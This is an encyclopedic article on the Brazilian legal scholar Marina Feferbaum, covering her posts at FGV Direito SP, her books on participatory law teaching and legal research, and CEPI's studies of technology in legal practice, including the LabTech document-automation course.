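# Marina Feferbaum: career, books and work at the FGV Direito SP innovation centre (CEPI)

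## Legal training and career at FGV Direito SP

Marina Feferbaum is a Brazilian legal scholar who works on how universities teach law and how technology changes lawyers' work. She is an associate professor at FGV Direito SP, the São Paulo law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private teaching and research institution. She teaches on the school's undergraduate degree and its professional master's for people already in practice. She also coordinates the school's Center for Teaching and Research on Innovation (CEPI, from its Portuguese name), its teaching methodology area, and FGV's Hub de Inovação Pedagógica (pedagogical innovation hub). *Ensino jurídico, inovação pedagógica e necessidade de construção de espaços plurais* (Andrade and Feferbaum, 2025) lists these as her posts at the end of 2025.

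Feferbaum earned her first degree in law (2006), her master's (2009) and her doctorate (2016) at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP). By 2012, before completing her doctorate, she held a senior post coordinating teaching methodology at FGV Direito SP. Her research includes human rights, though none of her job titles mention it. In the author's note to Feferbaum and Lima (2020), in *Formação jurídica e novas tecnologias*, she gave her fields as human rights and technology, Brazilian legal education, and methods of teaching law.

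### How the school set out to teach law

Law in Brazil is an undergraduate degree, offered by more than a thousand institutions. José Garcez Ghirardi, a lawyer and literary scholar who first came to FGV Direito SP to teach legal English, criticises the usual course in *O desafio de institucionalizar inovações no ensino superior* (2020). The teacher goes through the codes article by article, guided by legal scholars' commentary, while the students listen and later reproduce what they heard. Civil law, criminal law and the other branches are taught as separate subjects, often in separate departments. Ghirardi objects that real disputes do not keep to one branch. He also argues that students who learn rules apart from their effects never practise the skill that employers want, which is judging which of several legal strategies would solve an actual problem. As a result, in his account, Brazil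 has too many law graduates and too few lawyers ready for strategic work.

FGV created its São Paulo law school in 2002 as an alternative to that model, with participatory teaching and mostly empirical research, according to FGV Direito SP's *About FGV Sao Paulo Law School*. The founders began with the curriculum, replacing most traditional subjects with courses built around large questions, such as Crime and Society, Global Law, and Law and Economics. A class might start from mass incarceration, failing public transport or the transparency of government contracts, and students had to draw on economics, sociology and political science as well as legislation and case law. Ghirardi makes clear that the founders still considered a solid command of the law necessary, but not sufficient.

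The first entrance exam offered only 50 places. It consisted of essay papers followed by oral presentations and debates, so applicants experienced the teaching method before they were admitted. All the entrants attended the plenary class together and then split into two groups of 25 for workshops. The school did away with departments, and teachers met as a group to discuss every syllabus and decide which students passed. They had to use several forms of assessment that gave weight to participation and the learning process as well as the result.

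All this was expensive. Small classes brought in little fee income, the school wanted to offer generous scholarships, and preparation, supervision and marking required staff who worked full time on teaching and research. At first only FGV's money kept the arrangement going. The school has since widened its sources of funding, though Ghirardi still describes the foundation's support as central.

Staffing was harder still because Brazil has no teacher-training degree in law, and the people the school could hire had learned law from lectures and knew little or nothing about teaching methods. For two years before classes began, the school paid its future teachers to prepare courses and made them attend workshops on method. The teachers usually started with a text on teaching theory, moved on to practical problems, and then presented their draft syllabuses to all their colleagues for criticism.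 Separate teams wrote cases and other class materials.

Students worried that they were not learning enough law in the strict sense, and friends taking very different courses at other universities added to their worry. Inspectors from the Ministry of Education also had trouble, because their criteria separated substantive law (people's rights and duties) from procedure (how courts enforce them), while the new school taught both in the same subject. Ghirardi, writing about his own employer, reports that the first graduates did very well in the bar examination and at work, and that this settled most of the doubts. He concedes that stories of successful reform tend to leave out mistakes, but he gives few examples of the school's own.

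### Coordinating teaching methodology

FGV Direito SP asks its teachers to work in a way they never experienced as students, so it needs someone to keep the method going after the founding enthusiasm has passed. Ghirardi calls the risk crystallisation, meaning that once a new approach is accepted, people have more reason to repeat it than to question it. The school set up a teaching methodology unit to counter this. Its staff meet regularly with teachers to review their teaching strategies, and these discussions have led to frequent changes in the curriculum, topics and methods, some of them after heated argument.

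*O instante do encontro* (Ghirardi, 2012), a short book on the basic questions of law teaching, lists Feferbaum as coordinator of teaching methodology. The school was then called Direito GV. The book was the first in a project called *Ensino Participativo: Teoria e Prática* ("Participatory Teaching: Theory and Practice"), funded by the presidency of FGV. Feferbaum introduced the project with Adriana Ancona de Faria, the school's institutional coordinator. They define participatory teaching as a method in which students actively build their own knowledge and, in doing so, also learn to reason with it and apply it.

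The book covers five such methods. In Socratic dialogue, the teacher leads the class with questions. The case method starts from the facts of a particular dispute. Role-play gives each student a part to argue from, and a simulation takes the class through a whole procedure, such as a negotiation or a hearing. Problem-based learning starts with an open problem and leaves students to find out what law they need. The school's director, Oscar Vilhena Vieira, warns in the preface against treating any of these as a mechanical formula. A teacher has to fit the method to the students and the institution.

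Ghirardi goes further and argues that nobody who teaches can avoid choosing a method. A lecturer who repeats what his own professors did thirty years ago has made a choice, even if he doesn't realise it. New teachers often inherit a syllabus at short notice and feel unable to change it. Ghirardi accepts that this is common and probably sensible at the start, but he doesn't think it excuses them indefinitely. He suspects that many attempts at reform fail because people spend their time on what to teach and how, and very little on why.

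Ancona de Faria and Feferbaum wrote that many Brazilian law teachers were trying new things, but few described their experiments or shared good materials, apart from textbooks and schematic handouts. Their project therefore published free videos, interviews, papers, e-books and multimedia courses, and collected teachers' accounts of classes they had run. The coordinator's job therefore also involved reaching law schools across the country. The school also shares materials through its Casoteca, which its *Innovation* page describes as a digital collection of teaching cases built in partnership with the Inter-American Development Bank. The cases are by the school's own professors and by researchers it selected through public calls.

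In October 2013 FGV Direito SP started the Observatory of Law Teaching, a research project on Brazilian legal education. Its researchers combined their own case studies with public data from sources such as the education statistics institute INEP and the national statistics office IBGE. They covered regulation, the institutions that offer law degrees, the profile of teachers and students, and the curriculum, including teaching methods. The school's *Law Teaching Observatory* page lists reports on who provides law courses in Brazil, on federal student finance in law, and on the student body. Twelve representatives of public and private institutions from different regions sat on a scientific council that proposed themes and commented on the analysis. Feferbaum was one of four members from FGV Direito SP, with Ancona de Faria, Ghirardi and Luciana Gross Cunha; Ghirardi was its coordinator in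 2022. The project has since closed.

The school's teaching prize, the Prêmio Esdras, rewards participatory teaching activities, in which the student is the main agent of the learning. Anyone who teaches a legal subject in Brazilian higher education may enter, including those who teach law to students of other disciplines. Camila Bottaro Sales Coelho of Curitiba won the main award of R$5,000 in the fourth edition, according to FGV Direito SP's *Prêmio Esdras de Ensino do Direito* (2022). Her students used Lego bricks to work out whether a claimant should sue as the owner of a property or as the person who had been in possession of it, a distinction that matters in Brazilian procedure.

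Nitish Monebhurrun of Brasília received an honourable mention for a semester-long online simulation. His students negotiated a treaty on pandemic cooperation in groups, each representing states in a different economic and political position. For every article they proposed, they had to write up the context, the legal problem, the proposal, the arguments for it and the method behind those arguments. At first they presented their research without showing what it was for, and they had to redo the write-ups several times. At the end they defended the draft treaty before an ambassador.

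In one of the lighter entries, Nathalie Kuczura Nedel of Santa Maria had each student make a meme about a point of constitutional law and explain the law behind it to the class. Most of the students approved of the exercise in a questionnaire she gave them, but their approval doesn't measure how much law they learned. The prize booklet is best read as a collection of ideas that other teachers can copy. The school uses it that way, and the judges also pick activities for a public bank of participatory teaching materials.

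### Later posts

The table gives the year by which each post or role appears in print, so Feferbaum may have started any of them earlier.

| By | Post or role | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Coordinator of teaching methodology | Ghirardi |
| 2020 | Coordinator of CEPI | Feferbaum and Lima |
| 2022 | Teacher on the undergraduate and postgraduate programmes | Biographical note in a book edited with Ghirardi |
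| 2025 | Associate professor; teacher on the professional master's; coordinator of the Hub de Inovação Pedagógica | Andrade and Feferbaum |

The CEPI post may go back to at least May 2019, when Feferbaum and her co-author Stephane Lima sent their article to the journal. She probably became an associate professor later, since the notes on the editors of *Globalização, ensino jurídico e desigualdade* (2022) give that title to Ghirardi but not to her. She has kept her first post, coordinator of teaching methodology, which the 2022 and 2025 biographies both list alongside her CEPI role. The two jobs overlap, since the school lists the Observatory among CEPI's projects, under legal education.

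Unlike her other posts, the hub carries the name of FGV as a whole rather than the law school's, which suggests a remit beyond law. In the same biography, Feferbaum calls herself a "learner designer", followed by the name of Kaospilot, a Danish school, in brackets. No other qualification listed there comes from outside a law faculty, and this one fits a career spent largely on how to plan a class.

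Her recent writing on teaching has moved from method to classroom climate. The 2025 article, written with Denise Andrade, a law professor in Fortaleza, draws on a CEPI project that ran from May to October 2024 with support from the Lemann Foundation. The researchers studied how leading universities, especially in the United States, had handled conflicts over speech and inclusion, and what Brazilian universities could learn from them. They searched Google Scholar year by year, from January 2014 to April 2024, using English keywords such as "free speech", "cancel culture" and "institutional neutrality". The cases they found concerned racial justice, white supremacist movements, controversial speakers, diversity policies, and the protests over Israel and Palestine. This kind of search favours disputes that academics chose to write about, so it is a better guide to the debate than to how often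 such conflicts occur.

Andrade and Feferbaum conclude that universities should make room for plural and democratic dialogue, and that they can do so through participatory methods and by giving students a leading role. They argue that higher education must align itself with what the professional market expects, citing the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of more than a thousand large employers, in which seven in ten companies called analytical thinking essential, with resilience, leadership and social influence close behind. They also draw on the critical educator bell hooks, and open the article with a sentence from Ghirardi's 2012 book, in which he describes teaching law as a political task in a country where access to university is still restricted and unequal. The economic and political arguments are in tension. Employers may well want graduates who listen and cooperate, but a university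 that takes its aims from employers lets them answer Ghirardi's question of why it teaches, and their answer may differ from his or hooks's.

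## Books on teaching law and on legal research

Feferbaum's books are mostly practical. One helps students plan and write up legal research, and others help teachers decide what a course is for and how to run it. She wrote or edited all of them with other people. This section also covers *O instante do encontro*, which Ghirardi wrote alone.

### A manual for legal research

*Metodologia da pesquisa em direito* ("Research Methodology in Law") is an edited volume for students writing undergraduate papers, master's dissertations or doctoral theses. Feferbaum edited it with Rafael Mafei Rabelo Queiroz, of the University of São Paulo's law faculty. The two had edited *Metodologia jurídica*, a practical guide to the paper students write at the end of a course, in 2012. The newer book is also for more advanced researchers. Its second edition, from 2019, has 29 authors, including the editors. The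 2023 edition has 580 pages, and Queiroz and Feferbaum wrote its introduction, *Introdução* (2023).

The sixth chapter of the 2019 edition, *Meu trabalho precisa de jurisprudência?* ("Does my work need case law?"), covers one kind of empirical legal research, the study of decisions by courts and other authorities. Palma, Feferbaum and Pinheiro (2019) trace the rise of this research in Brazil to a training school that the Brazilian Society of Public Law has run since 1998, where students have produced hundreds of studies of the Supreme Court. Practising lawyers also need case law, because the current Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to explain why a precedent fits the case, or why they are departing from one that a party has cited.

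Palma and colleagues say that a researcher can't choose rulings to support one side, as a lawyer can for a client. They also warn students against criticising a court on the strength of one ruling, or treating its latest few rulings as its settled view. They consider a case-law study appropriate when only decisions can answer the research question, such as how a court separates racism from racial insult, or what its orders for free medicines cost the state. For other questions, a case study, an analysis of legal scholarship or participant observation may work better. They also include decisions made outside the judiciary, by audit courts, regulators and CONAR, the advertising industry's self-regulation council.

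The chapter gives the example of a student who wants to write about tax law. The student first picks an institution, the Supreme Court, and then a theme, the principle of legality, under which the state can impose a tax only by statute. The student then chooses a period, 2007 to 2017, and a type of case, the direct action of unconstitutionality, in which a party asks the Court to strike down a law outright. The authors ran searches along these lines in the Court's database on 16 May 2018.

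| Search | Rulings found |
|---|---|
| Tax law | 8,988 |
| Tax law and legality | 294 |
| Tax law and legality, 2007–2017 | 166 |
| Tax law and legality, 2000–2010, direct actions only | 40 |

The last row covers a different period, so the fall from 166 to 40 doesn't show the effect of the restriction to direct actions alone. Elsewhere the chapter gives 2,941 results for tax law and legality on the same day. That looks like a mistake, because a broader search, for tax law with either legality or one other principle, found only 405.

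The student needs a reason for each restriction. The authors also propose a test of stamina and sufficiency, which requires few enough rulings to read and enough to answer the question. They consider 1,000 Supreme Court rulings unmanageable, two too few to matter, and 80 workable.

The student still has to turn the topic into a question, for example by drawing on the chapter's pages on judicial reasoning and asking which arguments led the Court to uphold or strike down taxes challenged for breaching legality. The student then has to separate the reasons on which a decision depends (*ratio decidendi*) from remarks that the judges could have left out (*obiter dicta*). Before reading the rulings closely, the student lists what to record from each one, such as the date, the outcome, the precedents cited and the main lines of argument, because they may otherwise have to read everything again.

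The authors also reproduce the full record of one search for a study of the state's liability to non-users harmed by a public service. A keyword search produced 41 rulings. The researcher discarded 12 that concerned other kinds of liability, found four more under the Court's own subject headings, and added seven after writing to the Court for help. The final set had 40 rulings, plus one case on an issue that the Court had recognised as having general importance. Others can repeat or update the work because the site, date and search terms are written down.

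Quantitative research needs more care. Lawyers often call whatever they have read a "sample", but statisticians use the word for a selection that represents a larger group. Palma and colleagues advise students to consult a statistician before drawing a statistical sample, or to narrow the topic until they can read every ruling on it. Without a statistical sample, the conclusions apply only to the rulings studied.

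They are less strict about the categories a student uses to analyse the rulings, and see nothing wrong with adding or dropping some during the reading. That is sensible when a category turns out to be empty, but a student could also choose categories that favour their hypothesis. The authors ask for a record of every ruling added or removed, and a similar record for categories would help.

### Choosing how to teach

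In *O instante do encontro*, Ghirardi similarly advises teachers to settle the purpose before the method. He points out that "knowing law" can mean knowing the rules and institutions, being able to use them for a client, or being able to question them. A human rights teacher might go through the treaties and statutes, train students to file a habeas corpus petition (which asks a court to free someone the state is holding unlawfully), or have them examine how individuals, the state and the law relate to each other. Most courses mix these aims, but the teacher has to decide which matters most, because some methods suit one aim better than another.

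Ghirardi also shows how much participatory methods differ. A teacher using Socratic dialogue might ask whether a company that owns the rights to a medicine may refuse to make it while people need it. In one version, the teacher doesn't at first correct students' mistakes about property or the public interest, keeps questioning their reasoning, and may end the class without defining either term. In another, the questions lead the class to a precise definition.

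Christopher Langdell introduced the case method at Harvard in the late nineteenth century. Students analyse a series of judgments and work out the general principles for themselves. A lecturer who illustrates a rule with a story from his own practice isn't using the case method. Role-play and simulation are easier to confuse with each other. In role-play, students practise finding legal means that suit a client's aims, so the whole class can take the same side. In a simulation, they need opponents because they are learning to adapt to other people's unexpected actions.

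Ghirardi devotes a chapter to assessment. He accepts that universities owe the public certification of what students have learned. A single exam at the end of a course provides this, but it comes too late to help students improve. Teachers who also want students to learn from assessment have to give feedback during the course, and watch how groups work as well as grade what they hand in.

### Teaching as a choice about what law is

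In 2012 Ghirardi wrote that a teacher's choices define the subject and do not simply follow from it. Ten years later he and Feferbaum put the same idea at the centre of their introduction to *Globalização, ensino jurídico e desigualdade* ("Globalisation, Legal Education and Inequality"). The book grew out of a postgraduate course that Ghirardi taught at the school in the second half of 2020. The topics of its ten chapters include teachers' insecure work, the school's own scholarships and the experience of Black women who teach law.

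Supporters of globalisation want lawyers to help connect national legal systems, while critics hold lawyers partly responsible for growing inequality. Ghirardi and Feferbaum note that both sides treat law as central to globalisation. Law schools decide which authors students must read, which subjects are compulsory and which topics deserve research, and so shape what future lawyers take law to be. The editors conclude that people who teach law differently are constructing different objects, rather than treating one object in different ways.

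This is too strong if taken literally, since a tax statute binds people no matter how it is taught. It is more convincing as a claim about what lawyers notice. A graduate who has studied only the text of a tenancy law may be slower to see its effect on poor tenants as a legal matter than one who has also studied evictions. The editors give no evidence from graduates of how large any such effect is.

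Feferbaum wrote the second chapter with Denise Almeida de Andrade, who was also her co-author in 2025. They start from the view that globalisation has changed how people understand law and what lawyers need to be able to do. They cite a 2018 World Economic Forum list of the ten skills in greatest demand and count eight as soft skills, which is generous because the eight have to include several kinds of analysis and problem-solving. They also expected algorithms to replace professionals who do repetitive work, but not critical thinking, empathy or mental flexibility, which they considered inherent to human beings. AI systems have since taken on a good deal of analytical work, so critical thinking no longer looks safe from automation.

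Their argument about inequality has lasted better. Law, medicine and engineering were once careers for the sons of wealthy Brazilian families. Far more women now enter the legal professions, but they still face barriers to promotion and positions of power. Feferbaum and Andrade want teachers to ask who their students are before planning a course, and to treat diversity in the classroom as part of professional training. They focus on gender but acknowledge that class and race also determine who is heard. They believe that training lawyers for the market also means training them for society, and warn against blindly following the market's demands.

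### A guide to teaching by projects

*Ensino Jurídico Inovador* ("Innovative Legal Education", 2026) is a 120-page guide to project-based learning for teachers. Feferbaum wrote it with Clio Nudel Radomysler, Enya Carolina Silva da Costa and Guilherme Forma Klafke. Radomysler had also contributed to the 2019 research manual, which includes Klafke's work on how the Supreme Court reaches decisions as one of its examples.

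In project-based learning, students work on a real problem with no simple answer, decide in groups how to approach it, and make something that could help. The authors imagine a digital law teacher who sets her class the problem of regulating artificial intelligence. Everyone has to learn the basics of privacy and data protection, but groups may produce different acceptable answers. A group that decides to draft a bill must also study the interests affected and practise legislative drafting, while a group that wants the courts to respond more effectively needs to research case law.

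Law schools set projects, usually a court filing or a research paper, but the teacher has normally defined the problem beforehand. Feferbaum and colleagues want students to do more to define the problem themselves. They add that law schools tend to keep projects that are more open at the edge of the curriculum, in legal clinics, community work and electives. FGV Direito SP's LabTech, in which law students build a legal technology product, is itself an elective.

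The guide covers the whole course in order. The teacher first considers the setting, picks a theme, decides what students might produce and looks for outside participants. Once the groups form, students talk to people involved in the problem and narrow the problem down. They then plan a prototype and test their ideas before carrying out the project. Assessment covers the process and the product, and students also assess themselves, which fits Ghirardi's view that a final grade is not enough.

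Scholars disagree about whether project-based learning is a type of problem-based learning or a separate method. Some separate the two because a project ends in a product, while problem-based learning concentrates on investigating a problem and analysing solutions. The authors don't think the distinction matters much, because students lead the work in both. Ghirardi had noted in 2012 that problem-based learning often turns into long projects.

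### The case for participatory teaching

These books are better at explaining the methods than at showing that they work. Ghirardi writes that participatory methods, when teachers use them well, have raised motivation and the general quality of training, but he gives no figures. The condition "use them well" makes the claim hard to test, since a supporter can blame any failure on poor use. In their opening chapter, Feferbaum and colleagues rely on the imagined digital law class and on writers on education.

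Research on such methods in Brazilian law courses is scarce, especially compared with health courses. In a master's dissertation, *Inovação no ensino jurídico*, Cruz (2024) studied a simulated jury trial with three classes in the later years of a law degree. The exercise held students' attention, and participants thought it would suit other legal subjects, including as a form of assessment. Cruz concludes that it contributed effectively to learning. The results are encouraging, but attention and approval don't show that students learned more law than they would have from a good lecture.

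Cost is a more serious problem. FGV Direito SP developed its approach in small classes funded by FGV, but many Brazilian students learn law in very different conditions. In the first chapter of Ghirardi and Feferbaum's volume, Oton de Albuquerque Vasconcelos Filho and two co-authors report that the number of law courses rose from 235 in 1995 to 1,203 in 2017. They describe large education companies that attract students with low prices and save money on teachers. Across all subjects in 2018, 62.4% of new students at the ten largest education groups enrolled in distance courses, compared with 21.2% at other institutions.

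Ghirardi accepts that many students have no time to prepare and arrive too tired to take part, but he replies that the methods are flexible enough to work in very different settings, including Brazil's. This is true of some methods, since a teacher can question a large class about a drug patent, or have it analyse a judgment, without extra staff. Projects are harder because somebody has to supervise every group, find outside participants and assess the process as well as the result. The most ambitious forms of participatory teaching therefore probably need small classes and generous funding, though not all forms do.

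In their 2025 article, Andrade and Feferbaum worried that terms such as "active methodologies" had become so popular that people were repeating them uncritically. They wrote that every teaching method has limits, particularly when the aim is something as complex as collaboration or inclusion. They also called it a mistake to "demonise" the lecture, which puts the teacher at the centre but can still be critical and participatory. They listed everyday obstacles, including too few hours for the syllabus, about five months with each class, and desks in fixed rows that make conversation difficult. According to the article's authorship note, Andrade drafted this part and both approved the final text, so Feferbaum shares the position, although the wording is probably Andrade's.

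The project guide, which dates from about the same time, is more critical of traditional teaching, which it associates with students passively absorbing content on their own. It calls project-based learning a break with what most law courses do. But it also asks readers which parts of their present teaching they want to keep, and it allows a project to fill only part of a course. A teacher could lecture on data protection for a few weeks before the groups start work on regulating AI, and still follow the advice in both texts.

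## CEPI's origins and its first work on technology in legal practice

At CEPI, Feferbaum combined her work on teaching methods with research on law and technology. The centre studies how digital tools change legal work, and the school's teachers use the findings when they plan courses. The centre's first study of the subject ran in 2017 and 2018. In the same period, the school started LabTech, an elective in which law students learned to automate legal documents.

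### Origins and leadership

In late 2015 the Grupo de Ensino e Pesquisa em Inovação (GEPI), or Teaching and Research Group on Innovation, at FGV Direito SP was preparing a one-day seminar on digital currencies. FGV Direito SP (2015) announced sessions on the uses of Bitcoin, the companies trading it and the problems of regulating it. The group hoped to turn the discussion into a line of research and bring it into the school's courses. Alexandre Pacheco da Silva was to chair the session on regulation, and Mônica Steffen Guise Rosina the one on uses. The seminar programme doesn't include the name of the group's leader.

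CEPI probably grew out of GEPI, since the two names differ by one word, both bodies worked on innovation at the same school, and Pacheco da Silva took part in both. If so, the centre took its present name between the end of 2015 and 2018, the year it published its first reports on legal work. The starting dates of its projects can't confirm this, because FGV Direito SP's *Center for Teaching and Research on Innovation (CEPI)* includes the Law Teaching Observatory, which began in 2013, when the school may not yet have had a centre of that name.

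Pacheco da Silva earned his law degree and master's at FGV Direito SP, and then a doctorate in science and technology policy at the State University of Campinas. He has taught at FGV Direito SP since 2012, on subjects such as digital law, data protection and start-up financing. The school's *Alexandre Pacheco da Silva* lists him as coordinator of CEPI and founder of LabTech and of LENT, a laboratory for new technology companies.

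Feferbaum is not described as a founder of the centre in any of her own biographical notes. She and Pacheco da Silva are listed as joint coordinators in the 2025 authors' note she wrote with colleagues.

### Start-ups and human rights teaching

FGV Direito SP dates Legal Aspects of Innovation, one of the earliest projects now under CEPI, to 2016. It is an empirical project on the legal problems that new technology creates for established companies and start-ups. Its listed topics include intellectual property, contracts and taxes for start-ups, and fashion law.

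LabDoc, a teaching laboratory on human rights and the theory of the state, followed in 2017. CEPI runs it with the University of São Paulo's law school. Law students from several colleges learn to teach these subjects, using projects and their own experience as starting points. Partners have included Cursinho Transformação, a university entrance exam course, in 2017 and Cásper Líbero college in 2018. FGV Direito SP's *Teaching Laboratory* credits one of two reports on the fifth edition, in 2019, to Feferbaum, Clio Nudel Radomysler and Tatiane Guimarães. Radomysler alone wrote the other, as well as the report on the fourth edition. LabDoc has little to do with technology, but LabTech later used some of its methods, including group exercises in listening and cooperation.

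### The 2017–2018 study of legal work

FGV and Google Brasil supported CEPI's first study of the legal professions, *Tecnologia, Profissões e Ensino Jurídico* ("Technology, Professions and Legal Education"). The researchers wanted to know how ready lawyers were for work based on technology and how they could prepare for it. They sent a questionnaire to law firms, interviewed organisations that were already using or selling legal technology, and reported on new courses at the school. They published the results as *O futuro das profissões jurídicas: você está preparad@?* ("The Future of the Legal Professions: Are You Ready?").

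At the time, Brazilian courts and companies were experimenting with many kinds of legal software. Feferbaum and Lima mention a session in November 2018 at which the state court of Minas Gerais decided 280 cases with one click. The Supreme Court was testing Victor, an AI system for sorting appeals by theme. Membership of the Brazilian association of legal technology companies rose from 88 in February 2018 to 136 in November. Feferbaum and Lima call this growth exponential, but two counts are too few to show that, and some of the increase may have come from existing companies joining a new association.

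The survey questionnaire went to law firms across Brazil. *A tecnologia nos processos judiciais*, by Morais and Santos, two lawyers at the firm Dannemann Siemsen, summarises the results in detail. It reports that only 44% of respondents used software, mostly basic programs for tracking cases or managing money. CEPI attributed this to the size of most Brazilian firms, which have no more than ten lawyers, and to how expensive advanced tools are. Larger firms had more money to invest and were better prepared to automate legal tasks. Nearly all respondents nevertheless considered the effects of software on legal work important, and most thought those effects had already begun.

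More than half of the firms that went to court handled mass litigation, which involves large numbers of similar claims. Firms also used templates widely. CEPI took both facts as signs of repetitive work and concluded that there was ample room for more advanced software, starting with document automation. This is plausible, though a firm can use templates every day and still spend most of its time on work that no template covers. Feferbaum and Lima's article doesn't give the number of firms that answered, so readers can't work out the survey's margin of error.

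CEPI interviewed representatives of 35 organisations that it called "technological trailblazers". Some sold legal software, while others, including law firms, legal departments and public legal offices, used it. The researchers analysed the interviews with a program called Atlas, according to Pessoa's *Alguns apontamentos acerca da substituição das profissões jurídicas por máquinas* (2021).

The law firms among them had begun with simple tasks, such as scheduling, entering data in case-management systems and producing short documents, and moved on to harder ones as they gained experience. The largest gain was probably in productivity. Organisations that used technology for mass litigation had become more productive, because such cases are numerous, repeat the same arguments and bring in little money each. Interviewees said machines were replacing mainly interns, junior lawyers, paralegals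 and administrative staff. Jobs that consisted of entering, finding and sorting data by hand were gradually disappearing.

The same organisations were bringing engineers and programmers into legal teams. One interviewee described lawyers and technical staff designing tools together, so that the developers didn't need long to learn how the work was done. CEPI expected some lawyers to take new jobs that combined law with programming, and others to need at least a basic technical vocabulary in their existing jobs. It also expected teamwork, which lawyers had always needed to some extent, to matter more.

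The survey and the interviews give different impressions because they cover different groups. Oscar Vilhena Vieira, the school's director, thought the interviews gave a more faithful picture of the change under way. They are more useful for seeing where legal work might go. But CEPI chose the organisations it interviewed because they were ahead of the rest, so the survey is the better guide to what an ordinary Brazilian firm was doing in 2018.

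### Were only junior posts at risk?

Daniel Alves Pessoa, a law professor at the Federal Rural University of the Semi-Arid, wrote his 2021 article about CEPI's finding that replacement was concentrated in lower posts. He examined the wording of CEPI's summary and found that it mostly paraphrased the interviewees. He also argued that commercial pressure, better AI and competition between the legal professions would extend replacement well beyond these posts. Judges, prosecutors and private lawyers might each want more capable systems than the others had.

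Pessoa cites a 2018 FGV master's dissertation by Henrique Raimundo do Carmo Sperandio, which reported that one large law firm had gone from 1,070 lawyers in 2014 to about 500 in 2018, mainly because of management and automation software. Another had gone from 1,200 to 450. The cuts affected qualified lawyers as well as support staff. Pessoa acknowledges that the dissertation doesn't say how senior the lawyers were, so the cuts don't contradict CEPI's finding. He says his reading adds another possible meaning to that finding without overturning it.

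His point about the future is stronger. CEPI had asked organisations what had happened so far, and software that could only handle simple tasks would naturally have replaced the people who did them. CEPI's own summary left open how far replacement would go. Its finding describes early automation in 35 organisations, but it gave senior lawyers little reason to think their jobs were safe.

Large firms were still well ahead four years later. In a 2022 survey of 400 firms, CEPI FGV Direito SP's *Formando a advocacia do presente e do futuro* (2023) found that 48% of firms with more than 100 lawyers had AI-based analytical tools, compared with 18% of those with between 41 and 100.

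Worries about jobs have since spread to the whole profession. According to Demarest's *IA revoluciona a rotina dos advogados mas também fecha portas* (2025), Leonardo Sica, president of the São Paulo bar, expected AI to reduce openings for lawyers but also foresaw new jobs in legal engineering. APMP's opinion article *Ensino jurídico e a revolução tecnológica* (2026) predicts less hiring, fewer public recruitment competitions and lower fees.

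### LabTech

CEPI's researchers concluded that law graduates would need to solve problems quickly and creatively, work with people from other fields, and plan and run projects. Feferbaum and Lima doubted that lectures could teach these skills, and presented the LabTech course as a test of an alternative. The course and the research overlapped, with the first edition of LabTech taking place in 2017, before CEPI had published its results.

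Stephane Lima, a CEPI researcher, had completed a master's in constitutional law at the Federal University of Ceará in 2018 and was working on a doctorate at the University of São Paulo when the article appeared. She and Feferbaum both helped to run the course and observed it. Feferbaum contributed most of the theory, and Lima wrote more of the account of the classes and of the conclusions.

The theory comes mainly from the American educator David Kolb, who defined learning in 1984 as "the process whereby knowledge is created through the transformation of experience". In his four-stage account of experiential learning, a student has a concrete experience, reflects on it from different points of view, forms a general idea from those reflections, and tests the idea, which leads to new experience. In LabTech, for example, a student might write a rule that puts the wrong clause in a contract,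 work out why, understand how conditions work in code, and apply this to the next clause. Feferbaum and Lima also draw on Jennifer Moon, a British writer on education, who stresses that students in this kind of course manage much of their own learning.

The course lasted 90 hours, with 15 weekly meetings. Its partner in 2017 was Looplex, a Brazilian start-up with its own platform for document automation and a programming language, Lawtex, adapted for lawyers. The work had three stages:

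1. Looplex taught the students to use its technology, while the teachers helped them to form groups and agree on how to work.
2. The groups took part in exercises on cooperation, prototyping and giving feedback. This was the part of the course closest to Kolb's theory.
3. The students tested their code. They visited Looplex and could also consult other professionals of their choice.

By the end, the students had automated two contracts and two petitions. The contracts were a lease for space in a shopping centre and the articles of association of a limited company. One petition was a request for INPI, the federal industrial property office, to refuse a trademark, and the other was a request for a court to order the refund of overpaid ICMS, a state tax on goods and some services. The students presented all four to guests at a public event.

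### From a lease to a set of rules

Automating a document starts with deciding which parts stay the same and which depend on the case. In a shopping-centre lease, the names, the shop and the length of the contract are blanks that the user only needs to fill in once. Other answers change which clauses the lease contains and may lead to further questions. The following example is simplified and is not the students' own template.

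| Question | User's answer | Effect on the lease |
|---|---|---|
| How will the tenant pay rent? | A fixed sum | The user enters the amount, and the lease has an ordinary rent clause |
| How will the tenant pay rent? | A fixed sum or a share of sales, whichever is higher | The user also enters the percentage, and the lease gains clauses on reporting and checking sales |
| What guarantee will the tenant give? | A guarantor | The user enters the guarantor's details, and the lease gains a guarantee clause and a signature line |
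| What guarantee will the tenant give? | A deposit | The user enters the amount, and the lease leaves out everything about guarantors |

Whoever writes the template has to know the law. For instance, Brazilian tenancy law doesn't allow more than one type of guarantee in the same lease, so the user should be able to choose only one. They also have to test different combinations of answers, because a clause that works with a fixed rent may make no sense when the rent is a share of sales. Unlike generative AI, this kind of software only assembles text that somebody has already written and approved.

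Petitions are harder to automate because they contain arguments. To automate the trademark petition, the students had to work out the grounds on which a company might object to a new mark and what it would need to show for each. Feferbaum and Lima report that this research strengthened the students' legal reasoning, especially their ability to anticipate situations and arguments. The teachers hadn't planned for this result, which suggests that building a template can teach law as well as technology.

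### What the first edition achieved

The teachers based grades partly on class participation and on monthly logbooks in which students described their progress and difficulties. At the final event, selected professors graded the products, and the course teachers also took the presentations into account. Students graded the other members of their group, which led to useful discussions about how the work had gone.

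The four finished documents are the best evidence that the course worked. Law students with little technical background learned enough in one semester to build them, although Looplex helped with the programming. The article's evidence of the students' skills comes from the logbooks and the teachers' observations, so Feferbaum and Lima were judging a course they had helped to run. They kept the logbooks anonymous, but students wrote them for their teachers as part of the assessment and may have preferred to describe progress.

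The article has no comparison group and no test of skills before and after the course. It doesn't give the number of students or quote their logbooks. LabTech was an elective, so it may have attracted students who already liked technology or group projects. They might have improved just as much in another demanding course.

The article is also inconsistent about what the students gained. According to the abstract, the course helped them learn to solve problems quickly and creatively, work in diverse groups, and plan and lead projects. The results section lists "at least two" skills, translating legal language into technical language and working better in groups. Only group work appears in both lists. The finished documents suggest that the students could carry out a project, but the article contains little evidence of creativity or speed.

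Feferbaum and Lima acknowledge that some students at first resisted the technical vocabulary. They believe the students soon got over this, and point to the students' comments and the finished documents.

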